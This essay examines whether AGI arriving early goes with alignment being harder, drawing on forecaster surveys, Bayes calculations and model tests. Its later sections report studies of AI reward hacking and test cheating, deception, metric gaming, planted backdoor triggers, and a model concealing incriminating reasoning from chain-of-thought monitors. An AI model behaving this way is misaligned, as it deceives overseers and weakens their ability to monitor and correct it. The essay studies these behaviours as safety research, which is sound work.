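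A reply to Paul Christiano on LessWrong gives a fuller list of reasons to link early arrival with catastrophe. Christiano put the chance of a singularity, an extremely rapid transformation of the world by AI, at about 15% by 2030. The commenter thought that raising this to 50% should also mean expecting a faster takeoff, less competent governments, less effective coordination, less progress in understanding AI systems and fewer useful warning shots, and therefore a significantly higher probability of doom. Almost everything on this list reduces the time, labour or care that goes into alignment. Only the faster takeoff might also increase the work required.

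An example shows how completely the curve can hide the dependence. Suppose researchers will have done 5 years of work if AGI arrives early and 20 if it arrives late. The table gives the chance that each amount would be enough:

| | Early AGI, 5 years of work | Early AGI, 20 years of work | Late AGI, 5 years of work | Late AGI, 20 years of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 40% | 55% | 40% | 55% |
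| Positive dependence | 40% | 75% | 20% | 55% |
| Negative dependence | 40% | 45% | 50% | 55% |

Every row uses Lifland's figures for the chance of failure, which are 60% for early arrival (2025–2029) and 45% for late arrival (2060 or later). The rows differ only in the two middle columns, which describe situations that an ordinary conditional forecast doesn't cover.

A survey could ask about this dependence directly: "Suppose that researchers had done 20 years of work, at today's pace, by the time AGI arrived. How likely would they be to succeed if it arrived in 2029, and if it arrived in 2060?" Equal answers would imply independence at that amount of work. A higher chance for 2029 would imply positive dependence, and a lower chance would imply negative dependence. Respondents who find it hard to imagine so much work by 2029 could instead compare two cases in which AGI arrives in 2060: one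 where it was hard to build, and one where it would have arrived in 2029 but governments delayed it.

The question should also hold constant how seriously people take the problem. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates that the risk of AI takeover ranges from 7% under the plan with the most support to 75% if almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. This 68-point range is wider than the 45-point gap between his 2022 estimates for the earliest and latest arrival windows, though the outcomes are not identical. If an early arrival makes a weak effort more likely, his risk estimate would fall with later dates even if alignment were equally hard at every date.

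Another LessWrong poll, with 26 respondents, came closer to separating difficulty from time because it fixed the date and varied the method. For AGI built on 1 January 2030, the median chance of an extinction-level catastrophe was 60% if developers trained it on human feedback much as they do now, with no other breakthrough, and 50% if they used a new paradigm. If current methods are also more likely to produce AGI early, these medians favour negative dependence. They also count against the argument that learning from human text makes the current paradigm unusually safe. But the difference nearly disappears in the means, which were 52% and 50%. Respondents may also have imagined different amounts of preparation for the two methods.

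### Which arrival dates hold most of the risk

Someone deciding what to prepare for needs the conditional probability the other way round. Instead of the chance of catastrophe given an early arrival, they need the chance that AGI arrived early given that a catastrophe happened. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

P(window | catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | window) × P(window) / P(catastrophe).

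The rule requires a probability of arrival for each window, which the poll did not collect, but Lifland supplied his own. For 2025–2029, he gave an 8% chance of arrival and a 60% chance of catastrophe if AGI arrived then, so that window contributes 4.8 percentage points to the total risk. All five windows together contribute 50.45 points, close to the 50% that he had started from. Dividing each contribution by this total gives the share of the risk in each window:

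| AGI arrives | Chance of arrival | Share of catastrophes | Share of good outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2025–2029 | 8% | 10% | 6% |
| 2030–2039 | 28% | 31% | 25% |
| 2040–2059 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2060 or later | 38% | 34% | 42% |

Before rounding, the two windows before 2030 account for 10.8% of the risk, compared with 9% of the probability of arrival. In Lifland's forecast, early arrival is therefore only slightly more common among futures that end in catastrophe than among all futures. By the table's figures, a safety method that was ready only in 2040 would come too late for 41% of the catastrophes.

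The calculation is reliable only if the answers used in it are consistent with each other. Lifland checked that his were, which people often don't do. One respondent to the 2020 questions on LessWrong first put the chance of catastrophe in a fast takeoff at about 41%, then worked out that his three other answers implied 47.6%.

In Lifland's case, each period's share of the total risk depends far more on the forecast of AGI's arrival date than on how the risk changes with that date. Suppose a forecaster keeps Lifland's risk figures but gives AGI a 35% chance of arriving before 2030, 35% in the 2030s, 15% between 2040 and 2060, and 15% later. The share of the risk that comes from AGI arriving before 2030 rises from 11% to 39%, almost entirely because early arrival has become more likely.

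The difference in risk between early and late arrival matters more when the overall risk is low. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving before 2030, with a 30% chance of catastrophe if it does and a 2% chance if it doesn't. The total risk is only 4.8%, but 63% of it comes from arrival before 2030. Someone with these beliefs who wants to prevent a catastrophe has good reason to prepare mainly for an early date, even though they think it unlikely.

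The opposite can be true for someone very pessimistic. If the risk is 99% for the earliest tenth of arrivals and 80% for the rest, early arrivals account for fewer than one in a hundred good outcomes. Such a person might prefer to work on the later futures, where success is more likely.

Neither share measures how much a particular person could change. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, the newsletter version of its note on which dates to plan for, therefore multiplies the reduction in takeover risk that a person could achieve by the value of the future if AI does not take over. In its two sets of estimates, that future is 29% and 54% more valuable if the full automation of AI research comes in 2035 instead of 2027. A person would then have to reduce takeover risk by about 1.3 or 1.5 percentage points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good as a reduction of one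 point would do in the 2035 scenario.

Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately would pass this test and should focus on the early scenario. It expects donors to do better by planning for dates nearer 2035, because new projects need time before they can use large sums well. These comparisons don't account for how likely each date is, and Forethought warns that it could easily have given different estimates of the future's value on another day.

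How much extra research could reduce the risk from an early arrival also depends on the link between date and difficulty. In the example with 5 and 20 years of work, suppose a much larger research effort did 20 years' worth before an early arrival. The chance of failure would fall from 60% to 45% under independence, to 25% under positive dependence and only to 55% under negative dependence. Forecasters who agreed on the risk for every arrival date, and on how likely each date was, would calculate the same shares of risk from Bayes' rule, but they could still disagree by a factor of seven about how much the extra research would reduce the risk.

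## Whether people who expect AI soon also expect alignment to be hard

Most surveys ask each person for one arrival date and one estimate of the danger, so they can show a correlation across people but not how any one person thinks the two are related. The correlation could still be informative if people have good reasons for giving related answers.

### How separate answers come to be related

One possible reason for a correlation is that both expectations depend on how people think AI works. People who think intelligence is simple might expect AI soon, and might also expect companies to build it before anyone understands it. People who think intelligence is complicated might expect the opposite. If the correlation came from this disagreement, it would be some evidence of a real link between when AI arrives and how hard alignment is.

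Mood can produce the same pattern without any such link. Suppose a survey covers 100 gloomy people and 100 cheerful ones. Of the gloomy people, 70% expect AI before 2035 and 70% expect alignment to be hard, and the two answers are unrelated within the group. For the cheerful people, both figures are 30%. Together, they give these answers:

| | Alignment hard | Alignment easy |
|---|---|---|
| AI before 2035 | 58 | 42 |
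| AI later | 42 | 58 |

Among the 200 people, the correlation between expecting transformative AI early and expecting alignment to be hard is 0.16. Each of them might still believe that alignment would be equally hard whenever AI arrived.

The choice of whom to survey can also create a correlation. Suppose 400 people each expect AI either early or late and alignment to be either easy or hard, with 100 people holding each combination of views. All of them become AI safety researchers except the 100 who expect late arrival and easy alignment, who see little to worry about. Half of the researchers who expect AI early then think alignment is hard, compared with all of those who expect it late. A survey of the field would therefore show that people who expect AI early are more likely to think alignment is easy, although the two beliefs are unrelated among the original 400.

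### The general factor of doom

In November 2022 the researcher Jeffrey Heninger suggested that mood might explain much of the pessimism about AI. He had been reading a survey of climate experts. Those who expected severe damage from climate change, and had little confidence in current efforts to limit it, were more opposed to geoengineering than their colleagues were. Heninger had expected the opposite, since people who think current efforts are failing have more reason to consider other options. He guessed that each expert had an overall sense of how bad things were and used it to answer every question. He called this a "general factor of doom" and suspected that alignment researchers had one too, though he based this only on a vague impression.

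Readers offered other explanations for the climate result. One suggested that experts who favour a particular solution treat alternatives as competitors, and that alignment researchers who hope for a technical solution might be pessimistic about regulation for the same reason. Another pointed out that opposing geoengineering is different from thinking it would fail.

Heninger accepted that some answers should be correlated. For example, someone might divide questions about AI into those that depend on whether AGI is simple and those that depend on whether alignment is hard, and expect correlations within each group but not between them. Arrival date and alignment difficulty would then belong to different groups, so a strong correlation between them would suggest that people's mood was influencing their answers.

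Heninger then compared three pairs of answers from AI Impacts' 2022 survey of 738 machine learning researchers, including the chance of human-level AI within ten years and the chance that humans go extinct because they lose control of it. None of the pairs looked correlated, but he published no coefficients, and a correlation as weak as 0.16 would be hard to see by eye. He was unsure whether the respondents had detailed views about each question or lacked even a simple view that would connect them. He also noted that the survey probably could not settle his question, which was about AI safety researchers.

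Kokotajlo replied that beliefs about timelines, takeoff speed and the chance of doom should be heavily correlated, because an earlier arrival leaves less time to prepare and correct mistakes. He said he was surprised they weren't more correlated. His reason links arrival dates to doom even if alignment takes no more work when AI comes sooner.

Another commenter thought that only some pessimistic beliefs belonged together. In their view, the belief that current research will lead to AGI by default and with little warning could explain pessimism about timelines, takeoff, alignment and coordination. It could less easily explain why the same people often expect warning shots to change nothing, or why they are confident that somebody will devote large resources to AGI despite serious efforts to stop them, that computing power will keep getting cheaper on schedule, and that narrow AI has no strategic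 importance. Kokotajlo broadly agreed that these four beliefs should be only mildly related to timelines and takeoff. He wanted someone to measure the correlations to find out how much of a general doom factor people have.

One reader answered all of Heninger's questions. This reader leaned towards short timelines and a fast takeoff, and put the chance of catastrophe above 90% if nobody solves alignment. But they did not expect teaching an AI a system of values to be hard, and they thought good governance would be relatively easy to design, leaving aside enforcement.

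### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has since repeated its survey twice. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on the latest round, which was conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and analysed answers from 1,580 researchers. Their median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, compared with 2047 in the 2023 survey. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 10%, up from 5%. These medians don't show whether the researchers who expected AI sooner also gave higher estimates of the risk.

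Nobody appears to have published a correlation between date and risk for any round. The samples are large enough to detect a weak correlation, since AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 2,778 respondents for 2023 alone. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* links to the full set of anonymised answers for that year, and *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes Tom Adamczewski's open-source code for analysing them.

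AI Impacts asks some researchers when machines will be able to do every task, and others when every occupation will be fully automatable. In the latest round, the median answer was 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. An analyst would have to keep the two groups apart, because the difference in wording could otherwise hide a correlation. The risk question would also measure alignment difficulty only imperfectly.

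Many of the respondents may never have thought about how the two questions are connected. A separate survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that many AI experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had limited exposure to central AI safety concepts. That would fit Heninger's suspicion that some of the people in his data lacked even a simple model.

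Groups that meet because of their interest in AI risk give very different answers from AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard University event gave an average risk of 50.5% before it began, on a question adapted from the 2023 survey. The average among AI researchers was 16.2%. The paper attributes the gap partly to self-selection, but the question's wording also differed slightly and the surveys were more than two years apart.

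Such groups may also expect AI earlier. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit on existential security gave a median date of 2033 for a 50% chance of AGI and a median 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, compared with 2042 and 10% for the researchers. However, the two surveys used different definitions and took place at different times, and the summit's attendees already worked on these risks. If a correlation appears only when a survey combines such a group with other researchers, it might reflect who attends summits.

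### The reviewers of Carlsmith's report

Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI provides a more direct comparison. Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities for his premises. Ten reviewers with public comments gave figures both for whether the relevant kind of powerful agent would be possible by 2070 and for whether aligned versions would be much harder to build than misaligned ones:

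| Reviewer | Possible by 2070 | Alignment much harder |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 80% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 75% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 0.1% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 75% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 70% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 50% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 15% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 40% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 30% |

The table doesn't report a coefficient, but its two columns have a correlation of 0.52. Reviewers who thought early arrival more likely also tended to think alignment would be harder, a pattern of negative dependence between difficulty and arrival date.

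Ten people are too few to measure the correlation well. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.16 to 0.87, and Open Philanthropy did not choose the reviewers at random. The result also depends heavily on one reviewer, Thorstad, who thought the relevant kind of AI likely by 2070 but saw almost no chance that alignment would be much harder. Without Thorstad, the correlation is 0.89. Nate Soares of MIRI gave 85% for the date and 95% for a similar premise about difficulty, and adding him to the original ten raises the correlation to 0.58.

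General pessimism doesn't explain these answers very well, because reviewers who expected early arrival didn't consistently give higher probabilities for the other dangerous steps. The probability they gave for early arrival has a correlation of −0.44 with the premise that people will have strong incentives to build such systems, −0.36 with the premise that misaligned systems will cause very large damage, and only 0.27 with the premise that this damage will grow into the disempowerment of humanity. Difficulty and disempowerment have a correlation of 0.81, so a narrower kind of pessimism might connect those two. All of these figures are as uncertain as the first.

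Some of the reviewers' comments suggest why date and difficulty might be linked. Wallace, who gave low figures for both premises, suspected that understanding an AI's goals is closely connected with knowing how to build such an AI at all. If so, AI that depends on this understanding would arrive late and be easier to align. The anonymous engineer thought that developers might need better control over an AI's decisions to make it more capable, but still gave high figures for both premises. Soares expected civilisation to respond so incompetently that it would probably fail even if alignment were not very hard.

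The table cannot show how any one reviewer thought difficulty depended on arrival date, because each gave a single estimate of difficulty for all arrivals before 2070.

The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same questions to 21 superforecasters. Their medians were 80% for the date and 58% for difficulty, both higher than Carlsmith's 65% and 40%. Yet they gave only a 1% chance of catastrophe, compared with his 5%, largely because they thought a failure was much less likely to disempower humanity.

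### What separates worried and sceptical forecasters

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2023 study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues for the Forecasting Research Institute, looked at why people disagree about the danger. The researchers brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks of reading, forecasting and discussion. By the end, the median concerned participant gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%.

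The concerned group and the sceptics gave similar probabilities, 88% and 90%, that by 2100 someone would develop AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, which is close to a disagreement about alignment. The concerned group therefore expected both early dominance by AI and dangerous goals. However, the researchers had chosen participants for their disagreement about the risk. Choosing from the imaginary population of 400 only the people who expect early AI and hard alignment, or late AI and easy alignment, would likewise produce a perfect correlation between two unrelated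 beliefs. Rosenberg and colleagues did not report a correlation between date and difficulty across the 22 participants.

Their findings about worldviews suggest a shared cause other than mood. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they doubted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned participants gave such arguments more weight and started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Someone who distrusts long arguments may, for that reason, reject both the argument that AI will become dominant soon and the argument that it will have dangerous goals. This distrust could explain a correlation between the two beliefs across people even if AI that arrives early is no harder to align.

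Participants also paid attention to one another. Both groups would have found it highly informative to learn that their peers had changed their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think people probably treat such a change as a sign of new evidence. Even so, this influence means that 22 forecasts provide less evidence than 22 independent ones would.

### People who changed both estimates

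Tracking how one person's beliefs change can reveal more than comparing different people's beliefs, because it shows how that person responds to news. Suppose that before language models existed, Elena gave even odds that training on human text would lead to transformative AI. If it did, she expected AI in 10 years and thought alignment would need 10 years of work. If it didn't, she expected AI in 30 years and thought alignment would need 20. Once she learns that the method works, she lowers both estimates.

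Elena's earlier beliefs therefore contained a positive dependence, even if she never thought about it. In general,

Cov(T, D) = E[Cov(T, D | news)] + Cov(E[T | news], E[D | news]),

where the covariance, Cov, is positive when two quantities tend to rise and fall together. The last term measures how her two estimates would move together in response to the news. If the date and the difficulty are independent in each of her two cases, all the dependence comes from this term, so a person who has lowered both estimates because of language models may now reasonably treat the two as independent.

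Some researchers have moved in roughly this direction. The writer who guessed that the field has done 10–20% of the work on alignment has become less pessimistic over the past five years, mainly because of the properties of language models and progress in aligning them. Only the first reason makes the whole job smaller, since progress is work that researchers have already done. Dalrymple's estimate of the risk of extinction also fell sharply. If either of them also came to expect AI sooner in those years, as the average forecaster on Metaculus did, the combined change would resemble Elena's.

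Others have become more worried as AI has seemed closer. In *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, International Business Times quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as saying that people had expected AI in decades or centuries, but it might be only a few years away. He has compared the current path to Russian roulette. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano now sees a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Both statements could simply reflect having less time to solve alignment.

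In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, six concerned participants lowered their estimates of the risk. Three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had paid more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. These three changed their estimates because of how people responded to a more capable model, not because they had learned that alignment was easier.

Carlsmith's change of mind is easier to analyse because he had published each step of his calculation. According to *Power Seeking AI and Existential Risk*, he raised his estimate of catastrophe by 2070 from about 5% to more than 10% within a year. Raising the probability that the relevant kind of AI would be possible by 2070 to 100% would have increased the product of his original probabilities only to 7.9%. If he still multiplied the same steps, at least one other probability must have gone up. It could have been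 the one for alignment difficulty, high-impact failures or disempowerment.

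## Tests and release records of current AI models

Some people have revised their estimates because of how language models behave. Anyone can test that behaviour, but the tests give only indirect evidence about the dependence. Transformative AI has not yet arrived, so no experiment can observe how alignment difficulty varies with its arrival date. The tests can show how hard it is to make current models do what their developers intend. If transformative AI comes early, it will probably come from the same paradigm as today's models, so these results mainly inform estimates of how hard alignment is likely to be given early arrival.

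### From today's models to early arrival

The earlier example with two paradigms shows how the inference works. It gave alignment a 60% chance of being moderately difficult if current methods were enough to reach transformative AI and a 30% chance if the field needed a new method. Let q stand for the first of those two chances, which is the one that tests of today's models can change. Early arrival makes it 86% likely that current methods were enough, and late arrival makes it 27% likely, so

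P(moderate | early) − P(moderate | late) = 0.58 × (q − 0.3).

With q at 60%, the difference is 18 percentage points, as before. If good test results raise q to 80%, the difference grows to 29 points. If bad results lower q to 20%, the difference falls to −6 points. Good news about current models therefore makes the dependence more positive, while bad news reduces it and can make it negative.

The sign also depends on the 0.3, which describes a paradigm that nobody can test yet. If a new method had a 90% chance of being only moderately difficult to align, the dependence would be negative even with q at 80%. Good results might also raise both figures. Greenblatt expects many alignment techniques to work on other kinds of machine learning, and if a result raised both figures equally, the difference between them would not change.

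These tests are imperfect measures of alignment difficulty for two other reasons. First, transformative AI would be far more capable than the models tested, so a trend across increasingly capable models is more useful than one model's score. Second, difficulty is the amount of work alignment takes, but most tests measure how often a finished model misbehaves. A model that misbehaves half as often as its predecessor might have needed ten times as much safety training.

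### Misbehaviour in weaker and stronger models

Some apparent safety gains are gains in capability. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmarks across dozens of models and found that many correlated strongly with general capability and with the computing power used in training. If a model stops misreading instructions as it becomes more capable, that part of alignment needs no separate work. But a test that mostly measures capability is weak evidence of what a model would do if cheating were the easiest way to succeed.

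Later studies test directly for reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing the task the score was meant to measure. *SpecBench* (2026) gives coding agents long programming projects with tests they can use as they work, then runs further tests they never see. Weak and strong models both pass nearly all the visible tests, but weak models do much worse than strong ones on the hidden tests. The gap between the two scores is smaller for models that score higher on a general-knowledge exam, though even the strongest models have one. Some of this trend probably comes from competence, since a weak programmer who is honestly trying to do the job can write code that works only in the visible cases.

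*EvilGenie* (2025) tested models on 145 clearly specified coding problems and 9 ambiguous ones. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones cheated less on both kinds, but OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 cheated at higher rates on the ambiguous problems. The study could not rule out that cheating had only moved to harder tasks. Suppose a model cheats on half of the problems it can't solve. If it can't solve 60 out of 100, it cheats on 30. A stronger model with the same tendency might fail to solve only 10 and cheat on 5, but it would cheat on 30 again on a harder set with 60 problems it can't solve.

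The evidence on whether more capable models deceive less is mixed. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) measured deception by open-source models on prompts that gave them no reason to deceive. Larger models deceived less, but size accounted for only about a third of the variation, and updates reduced deception in some model series and increased it in others. *DecepEval* (2026) tested agents with and without an inducement to deceive. More capable models generally resisted the inducement better when using tools, but showed a weak tendency to resist it less well when coding. In long interactions, deception rates were often close to 100%, which made any trend hard to see. Claude models also resisted the inducement less often than GPT models with similar coding ability, so capability can't be the whole explanation.

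*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tried to isolate the effect of model size by comparing smaller and larger models within each of two families, on the presumption that their developers had trained them the same way. The test put the models under pressure to meet a performance target. In one family, the larger model tended to behave worse because it was better at gaming the metric. In the other, the larger model tended to behave better because it was more likely to recognise that a shortcut would do harm, refuse it and report honestly that it had missed the target.

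A model's release date can matter more than its size to how safely it behaves. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers started models partway through tasks in which they seemed to have already begun misbehaving. GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misbehaviour about 94% of the time, compared with about 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. Claude 4.5 Haiku managed about 92%, ahead of the larger but slightly older Claude 4.5 Sonnet at about 76%, probably because its safety training was more recent. If so, the improvement came from work developers had already done, and it doesn't show that alignment takes less work in total than they thought. Most models acknowledged the earlier misbehaviour less than 10% of the time, and the best, Claude 4.5 Opus, did so only about 48% of the time.

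### Consistent and inconsistent failures

The kind of failure also affects how hard alignment is. An AI that pursues the wrong goal should fail in the same direction again and again, while an unreliable one should fail in a different way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, usually gave models each question at least 30 times and divided their errors into two parts:

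error = bias² + variance.

Hägele and colleagues divided the models' error into bias, the consistent part, and variance, the inconsistent part, and calculated the share that came from variance. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about safety.

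In every setting, the share of error from variance rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The effect of model size depended on the task. Larger Qwen3 models had a smaller share of error from variance on easy questions, but on the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards a goal. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

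The share of error that comes from variance can rise without failures becoming more common. If a small model's error consists of 20 points of squared bias and 20 of variance, variance makes up half of it. If a larger model has 3 points of squared bias and 7 of variance, the share rises to 70% even though both parts have fallen.

These results are mildly good news for the current paradigm, because developers can reduce inconsistent errors without identifying a model's goals. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. But an agent acting in the world often can't use this method, because it can't undo an action and try again.

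The good news also applies only to tasks with a known right answer. Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks specified the intended goal well. They worry that if developers train a model towards the wrong objective, consistent error will come to dominate as the model improves. The experiment did not test this possibility, which is close to what Byrnes fears from reinforcement learning.

### How much correction larger models need

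Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, comes closer to measuring difficulty as an amount of work. For each fault, he models the effort needed to bring it down to a fixed rate as

B = aN^α,

where N is the size of the model, a is a constant and α shows how quickly the effort grows. If α is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than a budget proportional to the model's size. If it is above 1, correction takes up an ever larger share of that budget.

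The main experiment used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Canale gave them corrective examples and counted how many each needed to reach the target without losing more than two points on a general-knowledge exam. He then converted the counts into computing power. "Risky answers" here are those that favour power, wealth or self-preservation, or that resist correction:

| Fault | Rate before correction, smallest to largest model | α | Computing power needed if the model is ten times larger |
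|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 53% to 12% | −0.05 | 0.9 times as much |
| Risky answers | between 37% and 48%, with little trend | 0.48 | 3 times as much |
| Agreeing with the user's stated view | 61% to 96% | 0.89 | 8 times as much |

The first two faults became easier to correct relative to the size of the model. The third result is uncertain, because its interval runs from 0.52 to 1.27. This result also shows that a fault can become more common without becoming harder to correct. The largest model agreed with users most often, but in two of its three training runs it needed only 128 to 256 examples to reach the target.

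The trend may be less favourable for models larger than these. When Canale left out the models below 7 billion parameters, α rose to 0.63 for false answers and 0.59 for risky answers. At 72 billion parameters, he estimated the local value of α at about 1 for both, with wide margins of error. This can happen when a fault has several components. Suppose the total effort is 90N^0.5 + 10N^1.2, with N equal to 1 for the smallest model. The first component dominates at that size, and α is about 0.57. The local value rises to 1.02 for a model 100 times larger and 1.19 for one 10,000 times larger, because the second component dominates at those sizes. Someone who tested only small models would wrongly expect the effort of correction to keep growing more slowly than model size.

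Larger models also started with an advantage, because they gave fewer false answers before any correction. When Canale instead measured the effort needed to halve each model's starting rate of false answers, α rose to 0.57, from 0.09 on a comparable count, and he could no longer be confident that it was below 1.

He also planted a hidden fault, a hostile reply that appeared only after a particular trigger. When the safety training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the fault from models of every size. Without the trigger, the fault remained after 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes. The experiment kept the fault in a part of the model that safety training could not edit, so other hidden faults might be easier to remove. The contrast still shows that the values of α measure only the effort of correcting a fault that developers already know about, while alignment difficulty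 also includes the work of discovering the fault and inventing a method to correct it.

Canale makes no claim about the most advanced models, and his paper is a single-author preprint. His results suggest that alignment is easier, but they cover only known, visible faults in fairly small models.

### Automated alignment researchers

AI systems can now do some of the work of inventing corrections for faults in AI models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned each team of five agents, built from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, one of ten faults, including deception, reward hacking and power seeking. The agents read earlier research, proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and received a score. They shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

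For all ten faults, the best-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and the chosen methods did better than no correction in almost all of a further set of simulated conversations. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, at about $4 an hour per agent. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score benefited from luck because it was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

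A smaller experiment tested whether a model could help align a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Using about 2,400 training examples, it raised that version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 scored 156 and 158 on a general index of capability, so the result is only weak evidence about whether a model could supervise a much stronger successor.

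Automation mainly speeds up alignment research without changing how much work alignment needs. But the results are also evidence about difficulty, because a few hours of search and half an hour of training substantially reduced several common faults in small models.

Chen and colleagues did not test the faults that are likely to matter most for transformative AI. Their agents could improve only what a benchmark or an automated audit could score, which excludes new faults, very rare ones and research whose quality is hard to judge. Some faults may appear only during tasks that last for days, and each attempt to correct those would take much longer. The researchers also didn't check whether the corrections would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The agents cheated in about 2.4% of their attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in case it scored higher by chance.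 Monitoring caught these attempts, but the agents were not trying hard to hide them.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) examines research that is hard to judge. The danger is that automated researchers produce a convincing argument for trusting the next model, with an error that neither they nor the people checking it notice. For example, if the argument relied on 20 results, each with an independent 2% chance of containing such an error, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one was wrong. Failing to find a solution would be less dangerous, because people would know about the failure. Success on faults with clear scores can't be used to estimate how often errors would go unnoticed in research that is hard to judge.

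### The record across releases

Developers now publish their own alignment results with major models, and each new model usually does better than the last. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, calls it the company's most aligned model so far on an automated audit of behaviour, ahead of Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. While monitoring the model's use inside the company, Anthropic found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 responses. It judged that the model was trying to complete the user's task, not pursuing a separate goal. However, Opus 5 made up facts slightly more often than Opus 4.8. Earlier releases did not always bring improvement either, as Anthropic had found Mythos 5 roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 in its behaviour.

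Anthropic's estimate of alignment risk has not fallen along with the rate of misbehaviour. *Section 4a*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic considered the model its best aligned by a significant margin, but also thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 describes the alignment risk as very low, but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on the July card, quotes a judgment that the risk is very low but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview.

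These judgments are consistent because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. Suppose a new model misbehaves half as often as its predecessor but does three times as much damage each time. Expected damage is then 1.5 times as great. To keep expected damage constant, developers would have to cut the rate of misbehaviour to a third of the predecessor's. The standard that alignment must meet therefore rises with capability, and a falling rate of misbehaviour doesn't show that developers are getting closer to meeting it.

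OpenAI reported a similar mixture for GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the company's Critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. OpenAI also found Astra better at staying within what people had authorised it to do.

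However, OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor. Models like Astra write out a chain of thought before they answer or act, which OpenAI checks for signs of misbehaviour. Astra has more control than Sol over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. Most of this evidence comes from tests with such instructions, so it does not show that Astra hides misbehaviour in ordinary use.

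Reduced monitorability makes the other results harder to interpret. Suppose Sol misbehaves 100 times and monitors catch 90 cases, but they catch only 45 from Astra. Astra might have misbehaved 50 times and been caught at the same rate, or 100 times and been caught at half that rate. OpenAI's separate tests of whether Astra respects limits are evidence against the second explanation, but weaker detection could still account for part of the decline.

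### The developers' own grades

Anthropic ran most of the tests of Opus 5 itself, although outside organisations, including the UK AI Security Institute, ran some. A developer has a commercial reason to report that its latest model is safe. Both companies published unwelcome results, which makes it less likely that they hid bad news, but outsiders can't easily repeat tests that rely on internal tasks and monitoring.

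The tests change as well. OpenAI introduced new alignment evaluations with Astra and could compare Astra with Sol on them, but such comparisons don't form a single scale for tracking several years of releases. A developer may also replace a test because its newest models have mastered it, which can make progress look slower than it was.

Release records also cover a selected group of models. A developer can keep training a model that performs badly or decide not to release it, so published results show what developers can achieve before release, not how models turn out by default. This doesn't necessarily make the records misleading about difficulty, because correcting models is part of alignment work. But published results rarely show how much work each improvement took.

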